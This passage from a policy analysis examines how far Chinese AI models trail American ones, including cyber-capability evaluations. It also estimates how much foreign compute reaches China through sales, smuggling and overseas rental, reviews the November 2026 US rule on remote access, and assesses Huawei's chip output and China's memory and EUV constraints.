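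Epoch AI's figure also compares open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, but Anthropic reports that they increasingly keep their best models private. If so, the gap between the countries may be smaller than Epoch AI's figure.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test from July 2026, both covering only cyber skills. On 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models and V4 Pro about five. AISI also asked the models to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse. This longer test is closer to a real attack, but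 AISI gives it less weight because it has fewer such networks. The simulated network has no defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so success doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the Chinese models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The July results already suggested that Chinese models would find the newest American cyber skills harder to match. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot released on 16 July. Each model tested had to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.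 Those American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models step 28.5, though Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes ran the American models without their outer layer of safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them.

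Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, by Z.ai's own figures, ahead of the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But an October entry on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier on a combined cyber index. As with V4 Pro, the developer's figures are more favorable than the outside ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warns that testers who rent open models from outside companies may get a degraded version, which would exaggerate the gap.

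### Whether the gap has changed since 2022

No good measurement covers the whole period since the first controls. Tests hard enough for 2026 models are so hard for 2023 models that yaroslavvb calls the order of the early scores noise. The data are better from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. According to Interconnects, Epoch AI's index has shown a gap of roughly three to seven months since then.

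Within that range, the measures are moving in different directions. The UK institute's estimate of the cyber gap fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap between open and closed models was three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. A change of method could easily produce a one-month difference.

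Measurements from the last months of 2026 conflict more openly. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that in early October the best Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, was only 3% behind Anthropic's best on the public test LiveBench, with 81.1 points against 83.4. The gap had been about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. A percentage gap on one public test doesn't show how many months behind a model is, though, and V4 Pro had been close to GPT-5.5 on public tests but far behind on private ones.

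In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months. On an index published by Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, though these scores aren't comparable with earlier ones because a recent change to the tests slightly hurt Chinese models. The article attributes the widening gap to stricter rules on renting chips in other Asian countries and stronger defences against distillation. It also cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed its releases for lack of chips. This is the best sign so far that tighter controls widen the gap, but nine months is a forecast, made only weeks after the November rule on remote access.

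All these figures measure the American lead over China, not a limit on Chinese capability. Chinese models have improved about as fast as American ones, and a model six months behind in late 2026 is far more capable than the best model in the world was when the controls began. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, and none had a clear answer.

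### If China matches today's restricted models

China could soon match the cyber skills that American developers restricted in 2026. Mythos Preview dates from April, so a gap of four to nine months would put a Chinese equivalent between August 2026 and January 2027. Kimi K3's results in July fell well short of Mythos Preview's, and the UK institute warns that earlier gaps don't predict how fast others can copy such a large jump. But *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, said open models might be only five to seven months behind. The same month, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quoted a warning from leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating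 cyber threats. It seems safer to plan on China having such a model within a year than to count on the controls to prevent it.

Export controls can't take a model away from a Chinese developer that already has it. If the developer publishes the parameters, as Chinese companies often do, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. A shortage of chips also wouldn't do much to limit attacks, because they are cheap to run. The UK institute estimates that a full attempt on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. On 29 October Epoch AI published a study in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but hadn't yet been sent to users.

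The controls could still delay the next model. The UK institute describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and a few more months would let software makers repair more of the flaws that the best closed models find. The Firefox study shows a limit to this, because a published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. A further delay therefore helps most when users install updates quickly.

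Export controls are more useful against automated research, which needs large numbers of chips for experiments and for running many copies of a model. China could have excellent hacking tools and still be unable to run a research programme of that size. Controls may also be more useful against the very large training runs that people concerned about loss of control want to prevent, if dangerous systems need runs that large. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that controls can slow China in the near term but are unlikely to halt its progress in the long run.

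A halt that relies on chip controls alone would therefore have to set its limit above the capabilities that American developers already restrict, and accept that Beijing will probably have AI that is very good at breaking into computers. Beijing could use that AI to steal the parameters of American models it lacks the chips to train itself, though it would still need chips to run them.

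## How much foreign computing power still reaches China?

Chinese developers still get a great deal of computing power from foreign chips. Chinese companies bought some of these chips legally and smugglers brought in others, but the largest share is now chips that developers rent abroad. No government publishes totals, so analysts estimate them from company accounts, trade data and press reports, with wide margins of error.

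### Licensed sales

Legal purchases are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, estimates that China had legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000.

This stock grew in stages as the rules changed. Before October 2022, Chinese companies bought roughly 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s, the predecessor of the H100, which count as 62,000 H100-equivalents. Over the next year, the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, added about 155,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese buyers then took about 1.5 million H20s, equal to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. A similar AMD chip added about 22,000. The H20 has fast memory for its modest speed, and ChinaTalk thinks it may beat the H100 at running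 trained models. Nearly half of China's legal imports, measured in H100-equivalents, are therefore better at running models than at training them.

President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales could have changed this, because an H200 counts as a full H100-equivalent. Besides the limit of half of American shipments, the rule that followed in January (Federal Register, 2026) requires the exporter to show that the sale won't take factory capacity away from American customers, and the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties don't get remote access. An official statement in July 2026 described shipments as "minimal", and Singh wrote in November, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, that Nvidia had lost access to the Chinese market.

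The number is low despite strong Chinese demand. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a disclosure in the US House of Representatives showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. That is more than twice the computing power China had legally imported until then. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, and it returned the applications without acting on them. A change of policy in Washington could therefore make licensed sales the largest channel within a year or two.

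### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range from 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk assumes that most were H100s and H200s, since smugglers have little reason to take risks for weaker chips, so it counts them as 140,000 H100-equivalents. Its simulation for 2025, which drew each uncertain quantity at random many times, gave a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk expected an increase because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips went on sale in large numbers that year, and the most popular of them, the B200, has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. The restrictions on the H20 also gave Chinese firms more reason to use the black market.

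Prices give a rough check on the 2025 figure. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China illegally in one quarter of 2025. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* puts the cost of an installed Blackwell chip at roughly $70,000, so $1 billion would buy about 14,000 of them, or 36,000 H100-equivalents. Four such quarters would bring in about 140,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of ChinaTalk's median. But the $1 billion is a minimum, and other evidence points to more. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* cites an Epoch AI analysis that found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia alone between April 2024 and June 2025.

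Prosecutors have dealt with much smaller amounts. In a case that the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, a Texas company exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, could turn out to be far larger. Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, and Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that it also diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. ChinaTalk writes that the Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation, and that Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals. At $70,000 a chip, $7.5 billion would pay for about 107,000 Blackwells, or roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has shown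 publicly how many of them reached China. Chips that served Chinese customers from Malaysia belong under remote access, and an analyst who doesn't know where the chips are may count them twice or not at all.

Estimates put the chips that crossed into China at a few billion dollars a year, which fits Amodei's view that smugglers could hardly hide $10 billion. Megaspeed is a harder case for his argument because, as a data-centre company in Singapore, it could buy chips openly, and it is difficult for investigators to find out what happened to them afterwards.

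Banned chips turn up inside China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions that Nvidia B300s, an advanced Blackwell model, were recently found in a data centre that China Telecom uses. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report on a contract for Moonshot to rent 32 B300 servers, though Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server holds the usual eight chips, the contract covers about 870 H100-equivalents, which is useful for experiments but much too little to train a leading model.

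### Renting chips abroad

Remote access is probably the largest of the three channels. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad in November 2026, roughly a fifth of all Chinese AI compute. Rented chips are in much larger clusters than China's own chips usually are, so they make up about a third of the compute China can use for the most advanced training. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

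The Institute for Progress got a similar figure. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on its study, gives 1 million rented H100-equivalents out of a total of 4.6 million in 2026 (about 22%), rising to 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027 (about 32%). Singh gives the institute's shares as a quarter and a third. The institute calls for stricter rules on renting, and its forecast describes what would happen without them.

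The rented chips are concentrated in a few places, which should make enforcement easier. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's records of large data centres to count sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Capacity there grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. About 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants is in three Johor sites, two of which belong to the operator DayOne. But the tenants' identities are partly guesswork, and the records may not include smaller sites.

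### The chips behind the newest Chinese models

In November 2026, UnemploymentLabs, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Blackwell chips to create six recent models, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a licence, and the group knew of none for these companies.

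Its method relies on the random numbers that a developer fills a model with before training. A program generates them from a starting value called a seed. The GPU divides this work among its processor cores, so the order of the numbers depends on how many cores it has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the counts as 132 for the H100's generation, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300, which are also Blackwell chips. Training changes most of the numbers, but some stay almost the same. The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts to see which one reproduced the ones that had barely changed.

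Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report, says that a real B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers tested for DeepSeek's V4 Flash, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not reproduce them. The researchers also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and Financial Express reports that it was right every time.

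The evidence is weaker on how the companies trained the models and where the chips were. A developer could generate the starting numbers on one machine and train the model on another. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the group as saying its results support the inference that Blackwell chips did the training "without proving" it. The results also don't show whether the chips were in Hangzhou or Johor, or whether anyone broke the law. Soha adds that the group hasn't named the OpenAI and Anthropic researchers it says checked the work, and that no outside team has repeated all the tests on real chips.

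None of the four companies had commented when The Vanguard reported the findings. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made a similar accusation against Moonshot in July, writing that it had acquired servers with GB300s and used others in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment then either, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

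The study estimates that V4 Pro and Kimi K3 each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two or three months. The researchers aren't confident in these numbers, but the numbers are plausible, since either smugglers or a single Johor data centre could supply that many chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore didn't need to break the controls on a huge scale to train models that were four to eight months behind the best American ones.

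### The total

| Channel | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales up to early 2026 | 460,000 (395,000 to 570,000) | Sales data and company filings |
| Smuggling in 2024 | 140,000 (17,500 to 780,000) | Think-tank estimate |
| Smuggling in 2025 | 312,000 | Median of a simulation |
| Remote access in 2026 | 1 to 1.2 million | Two separate estimates |

Together these come to about 2 million H100-equivalents, about 900,000 of them in China and the rest abroad. The total excludes any chips smuggled in during 2026 and chips that Chinese firms designed and had made in foreign factories.

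Estimates of China's total compute, including its own chips, range more widely. ChinaTalk's April estimate was 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Its November figures imply about 6 million, and the Institute for Progress's estimate is in between. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* checked the April figure by estimating how much compute China's AI services need, and also got 2.8 million. This match is only limited support for the April figure, because the calculation assumes that 20% of chips are working at any moment. The author considers anything from 10% to 30% possible, which would give 5.6 million at the low end and 1.9 million at the high end.

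### The rule of November 2026

US rules already required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in any country, but it was unclear whether they also covered renting computing power to such a company. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau once advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau reversed that advice on 16 November 2026 with a rule that took effect three days later.

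Suppose a server maker wants to sell Nvidia chips to a data centre in Johor.

1. The seller looks at the destination. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence for advanced chips, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. A buyer with an American parent company is exempt if the seller sends the bureau monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies.
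2. The seller finds out who will use the data centre. It must obtain the operator's own customer checks, which have to cover whether anyone in China or another country under a US arms embargo owns or controls a customer. If the operator can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation until it has cleared up the doubt.
3. The seller adds up the computing power that such customers get at the site. The limit is 12 million TPP, which The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) translates into 758 H100s or 223 B300s. Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one.
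4. Above the limit, the seller needs a licence for a data centre anywhere outside the United States. The bureau will decide case by case. Its rule exempts computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks the next video in an app.
5. The duty continues after delivery. If the data centre later takes on Chinese tenants above the limit, the operator itself needs a licence. Operators that already had such tenants got 90 days to obtain one, which means until mid-February 2027.

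The bureau also claims that some of this was already illegal. It reads a 2023 rule as covering chips for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and it has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Many operators had believed otherwise, and Tom's Hardware still wrote in mid-November that, as far as it could tell, renting Blackwell chips abroad was legal.

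### What 750 H100s can do

The limit is low compared with the clusters that train leading models. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, 750 H100s running at 35% of their peak of 10^15 FLOP a second would perform

750 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

This run would use about half the computing power that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek's R1, and twice the threshold above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs. It would use only about one 250th of the estimate for Grok 4. At the same rate, 750 H100s would need about 60 years to match Grok 4.

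A Chinese developer that stays under the limit can't train a leading model from scratch on rented chips, but it can refine an open-weight model or run a finished one for many users. It can also rent from several data centres if they aren't linked. Twenty of them, each just under the limit, would provide about 15,000 H100s. The developer couldn't combine them into one large training run without linking them, but it could run separate experiments at each site, which make up much of AI research. However, all Chinese customers of a data centre share its 12 million TPP limit, so a developer would rarely get the whole amount. Someone would also have to organise the renting without an operator or seller noticing.

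### What better enforcement could close

ChinaTalk modelled how much the rule would slow the growth of China's compute in large clusters. In its model, each tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops would, by the end of 2028, delay China by a little over a month in reaching a given level of such compute. Its headline figure of six months therefore corresponds to stopping somewhat more than half of the rented compute. These delays would add to the American lead in compute but would not cap China's compute.

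The rule may not stop even half, for several reasons. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If the bureau interprets the exemption for recommendation software broadly, much of that capacity could stay. The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects the bureau to clarify this. WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has the legal authority for all of the rule, because Congress has considered but not passed a bill to grant that authority.

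Early signs suggest the rule has had some effect. In late November Tom's Hardware cited a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in the region. Oracle had cancelled a planned lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent earlier that month, and Nvidia had told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from outside China. Some tenants may be waiting for licences, so it is too early to say how much capacity China has lost permanently.

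Smuggling needs a different remedy, because the seller of a smuggled chip often doesn't know where it went. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on someone being able to verify how a chip is used after its sale, but provide no way to do so. One proposed remedy is to check the chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip in Johor can answer a server in Singapore almost at once, while a chip on Hainan, the nearest large part of China, would need about 20 thousandths of a second for the round trip. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, though slow networks often delay replies from chips that haven't moved.

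Regular checks of this kind would make it much harder to buy chips for Malaysia and send them to China, as Megaspeed is suspected of doing. An inspector would know within days that some chips had stopped responding. But the checks wouldn't recover those chips or reveal who is renting the ones still in Malaysia. Chips that could measure their own use would reveal more, but Ansari cites an estimate that this feature would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough chips. Simpler tools are probably better for monitoring rentals. Operators already keep billing records, and Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

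A government can cut off access to rented chips even after they are sold, while China can keep using the chips on its own territory whatever Washington does next. The 900,000 H100-equivalents there are scattered among many owners, and a good part of them are H20s. But if Beijing gathered a tenth of them in one place and got 35% of their peak speed, they would perform about 10^27 FLOP in a year. That is twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and China could reach it without any more foreign chips or any made in China.

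## Can China make enough advanced chips itself?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which designs most of China's AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026. Together they will have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, nearly as much as all the foreign chips in China. Because Washington has no direct control over what Chinese factories sell to Chinese customers, it can only limit the machines, parts and memory that those factories need from abroad.

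### The processors

Each Ascend chip combines two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with memory mounted beside them. SMIC prints the dies for the newest model, the Ascend 950, with DUV machines and repeated exposures. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its next generation of chips. It expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser. David Dai of the broker Bernstein is more pessimistic and thinks Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

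Repeated exposures also spoil more dies, especially large ones, because defects fall on a silicon wafer more or less at random. The yield, or share of good dies, is roughly e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70% of those work, the same defect density leaves only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and for the 950 Huawei cut them to about 400. By the same formula, that would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%, close to the 40% that industry insiders gave the Hindustan Times. The usual yield is 80%. The smaller dies also reduced computing power, on paper from about 80% of an H100's for the 910C to about half for the 950.

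Even so, SMIC probably has enough factory space for the chips Huawei makes now. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, and at a 40% yield about 57 of them work, enough for 28 two-die chips. A year's output of 1.5 million chips therefore needs about 53,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a plan to increase it fivefold to 100,000, which implies that SMIC started from only about 20,000. Even at 20,000 a month, SMIC could make Huawei's wafers for the year in under three months. Phone chips and other customers take up much of the remaining capacity, and the real yield may be worse, but logic dies don't seem to be limiting Huawei's output in 2026.

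### The memory

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) now limits China's output of advanced chips. In October, Reuters reported that CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary working memory, would start limited production of an advanced type of HBM called HBM3E within two months, although only 20 to 30% of its output was usable. SK Hynix gets about 70%, so CXMT needs nearly three times as many wafers to make the same amount of good memory. According to the Reuters report, published in The Standard as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, CXMT is going ahead because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory to raise their output, and several have raised their prices by 20 to 50%.

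Until now Huawei has relied heavily on foreign parts. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US rules, and a teardown of the 910C found Korean memory next to them. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before US controls took effect. Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026.

Huawei responded by designing a version of its new chip, the 950PR, that does without HBM. When running a model, a chip mostly does arithmetic while it reads the prompt, but it has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly while it writes the answer. The 950PR suits reading and uses slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity. Another version, the 950DT, has HBM and suits writing. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows, with H100-equivalents calculated from each chip's specified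 performance.

| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | Korean HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. The figure for Chinese HBM may also be too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, written for Tom's Hardware after CXMT's results of 30 October, says no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project, and Huawei doesn't say who makes the HBM it designs. But if all those chips were delayed until 2027, the total for 2026 would fall by only about an eighth.

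A larger drop could follow once the Korean stock is gone. Epoch AI thinks that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would reach about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, after CXMT had more than tripled the number of wafers it uses for HBM. Epoch AI expects SMIC's weaker dies to become the larger handicap at about that time, because Nvidia will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte of memory. In its optimistic case for 2030, Chinese factories start 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year.

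### Where "4% of Nvidia" comes from

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that Huawei would produce 4% as much aggregate compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The figures match those in Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that argues against selling H200s to China. McGuire multiplied the performance of each chip, taken from the two companies' published roadmaps, by his own assumptions about how many they would make.

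Anthropic quoted McGuire's high case, which is more favorable to Huawei. It assumes two million Ascend chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, against 6.75 million and about 10 million from Nvidia. McGuire's middle case has half as many Ascend chips, which puts Huawei's share under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Epoch AI also estimates just under 4% for 2026, or 6% at the extreme, but it expects fewer Ascend chips than McGuire's high case and fewer Nvidia chips, 5.9 million, which are equivalent to 23 million H100s.

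Huawei's share falls because Nvidia grows faster. In McGuire's high case, Huawei's share halves from 2026 to 2027, but its output rises from about 1.3 million H100-equivalents to 2 million. Whether controls can cap China's AI capability depends on that output rather than on Huawei's share.

Higher estimates of Chinese output mostly count dies rather than finished chips. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else, but this doesn't account for the memory the chips need. McGuire cites an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, for lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance*, which relays a Bloomberg report, gives a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Each chip takes two dies, so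 this would make only about half as many chips as Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million. CSIS projected 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025 together, which looks too high given Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000 for 2025.

Bernstein forecasts that Chinese firms will supply 55% of the country's AI chips by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and will have more capacity than China needs by 2028, according to Forkast. But these percentages are shares of the Chinese market, so they can rise quickly when Nvidia leaves, even if that market stays small by American standards.

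Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also design AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI compute made in China, which would put national output in 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

### The training run this could support

If someone put all of Huawei's 2026 output into one training run and got 35% of its peak speed for 90 days, as in the earlier calculations, the run would come to

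880,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP,

or nearly five times the estimate for Grok 4. That is too generous. The 950PR's slow memory makes it a poor training chip, and leaving it out reduces the run to about 1.4 × 10^27. DeepSeek's researchers also found that a 910C does about 60% of the work of an H100, not the 80% on its data sheet. If the 950DT falls short by as much, the result is about 10^27, twice Grok 4.

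No developer will get all of these chips, since Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all placed large orders and need most of their chips to serve customers. A developer with a tenth of the chips, which Huawei made in a single year, could do about 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and 4 × 10^26 in a year. The yearly figure is roughly the compute used for Grok 4 and 100 times the amount used for DeepSeek's R1. CSIS argues more generally that a country's total matters less than whether it can gather enough chips in one place for one developer.

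Huawei has some experience combining many chips into one system. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that they work almost like one machine, and City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* quotes the company as saying it has installed more than 1,000 of them. If each has 384 chips, they come to about 300,000 H100-equivalents. In its next system, which has 8,192 chips, Huawei can't link every chip to every other at full speed, so distant chips will have to share slower connections. Epoch AI thinks good software might make up for much of this, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show whether it does.

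### Training on Chinese chips, or only running on them

The best-documented attempt to train a leading model on Chinese chips failed. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's. A training run uses thousands of chips in sync for weeks, so a fault that would only slow down a chatbot can stop the whole run.

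Ascend chips work much better for running models than for training them. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model, and Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's whole range of Ascend systems could run it on the day of release. The chip traces described in the previous section suggest that DeepSeek used Nvidia's Blackwell chips to create the model. Every Ascend chip that answers users' questions frees a foreign chip for training, so Chinese chips can add to China's training capacity even if nobody trains on them.

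One failed run doesn't prove that Ascend chips are useless for training, and both the hardware and the software have improved since. Huawei planned to ship the 950DT in the last quarter of 2026. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has moved the training version of the 950DT's successor forward by three quarters, but that the company admits supply can't keep up with demand.

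### China's own EUV machine

A Chinese EUV machine would lift the limit on SMIC's dies. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), former ASML engineers worked on it under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would come later. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to make a difference until after 2030.

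Optics are the main gap. ASML gets its mirrors and lenses from the German firm Zeiss, and Chinese engineers have struggled to match them, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The light source is another gap. In autumn 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a 15-watt source but didn't switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* estimates that it will take three to five years to reach the market. ASML's sources produced about 10 watts in 2007 and only 11 watts in 2012. Its later machines, with 125 to 150 watts, were at first still far too weak for mass production. A Chinese team that can study finished ASML machines should need less time than ASML did, but nobody knows how much less.

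The most optimistic dates for Chinese EUV machines have passed. CSIS relayed a report that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed to make 5-nanometre chips with it in 2026. According to a Russian report, *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, and the industry was still using DUV.

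Huawei is also trying to make denser chips without EUV by stacking two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The Mate 90 phone, launched in October, already has such a chip, and Huawei hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Epoch AI doesn't expect a stacked Ascend chip until 2030, because a stack fails if either layer is bad. At the yields in its earlier example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from the largest AI dies would. Stacking also takes twice as much silicon per chip, so it makes each chip faster without easing the pressure on SMIC's factories.

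### Whether the controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics say the export controls guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market. Chinese companies used to prefer Nvidia, and a Chinese rival without customers couldn't fund better products or learn from customer complaints. The figures since 2022 fit this account. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's chief executive says his company's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Bernstein estimates that Chinese firms' share of chipmaking tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Huawei also funds Chinese lithography companies and presses SMIC to use their machines, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*.

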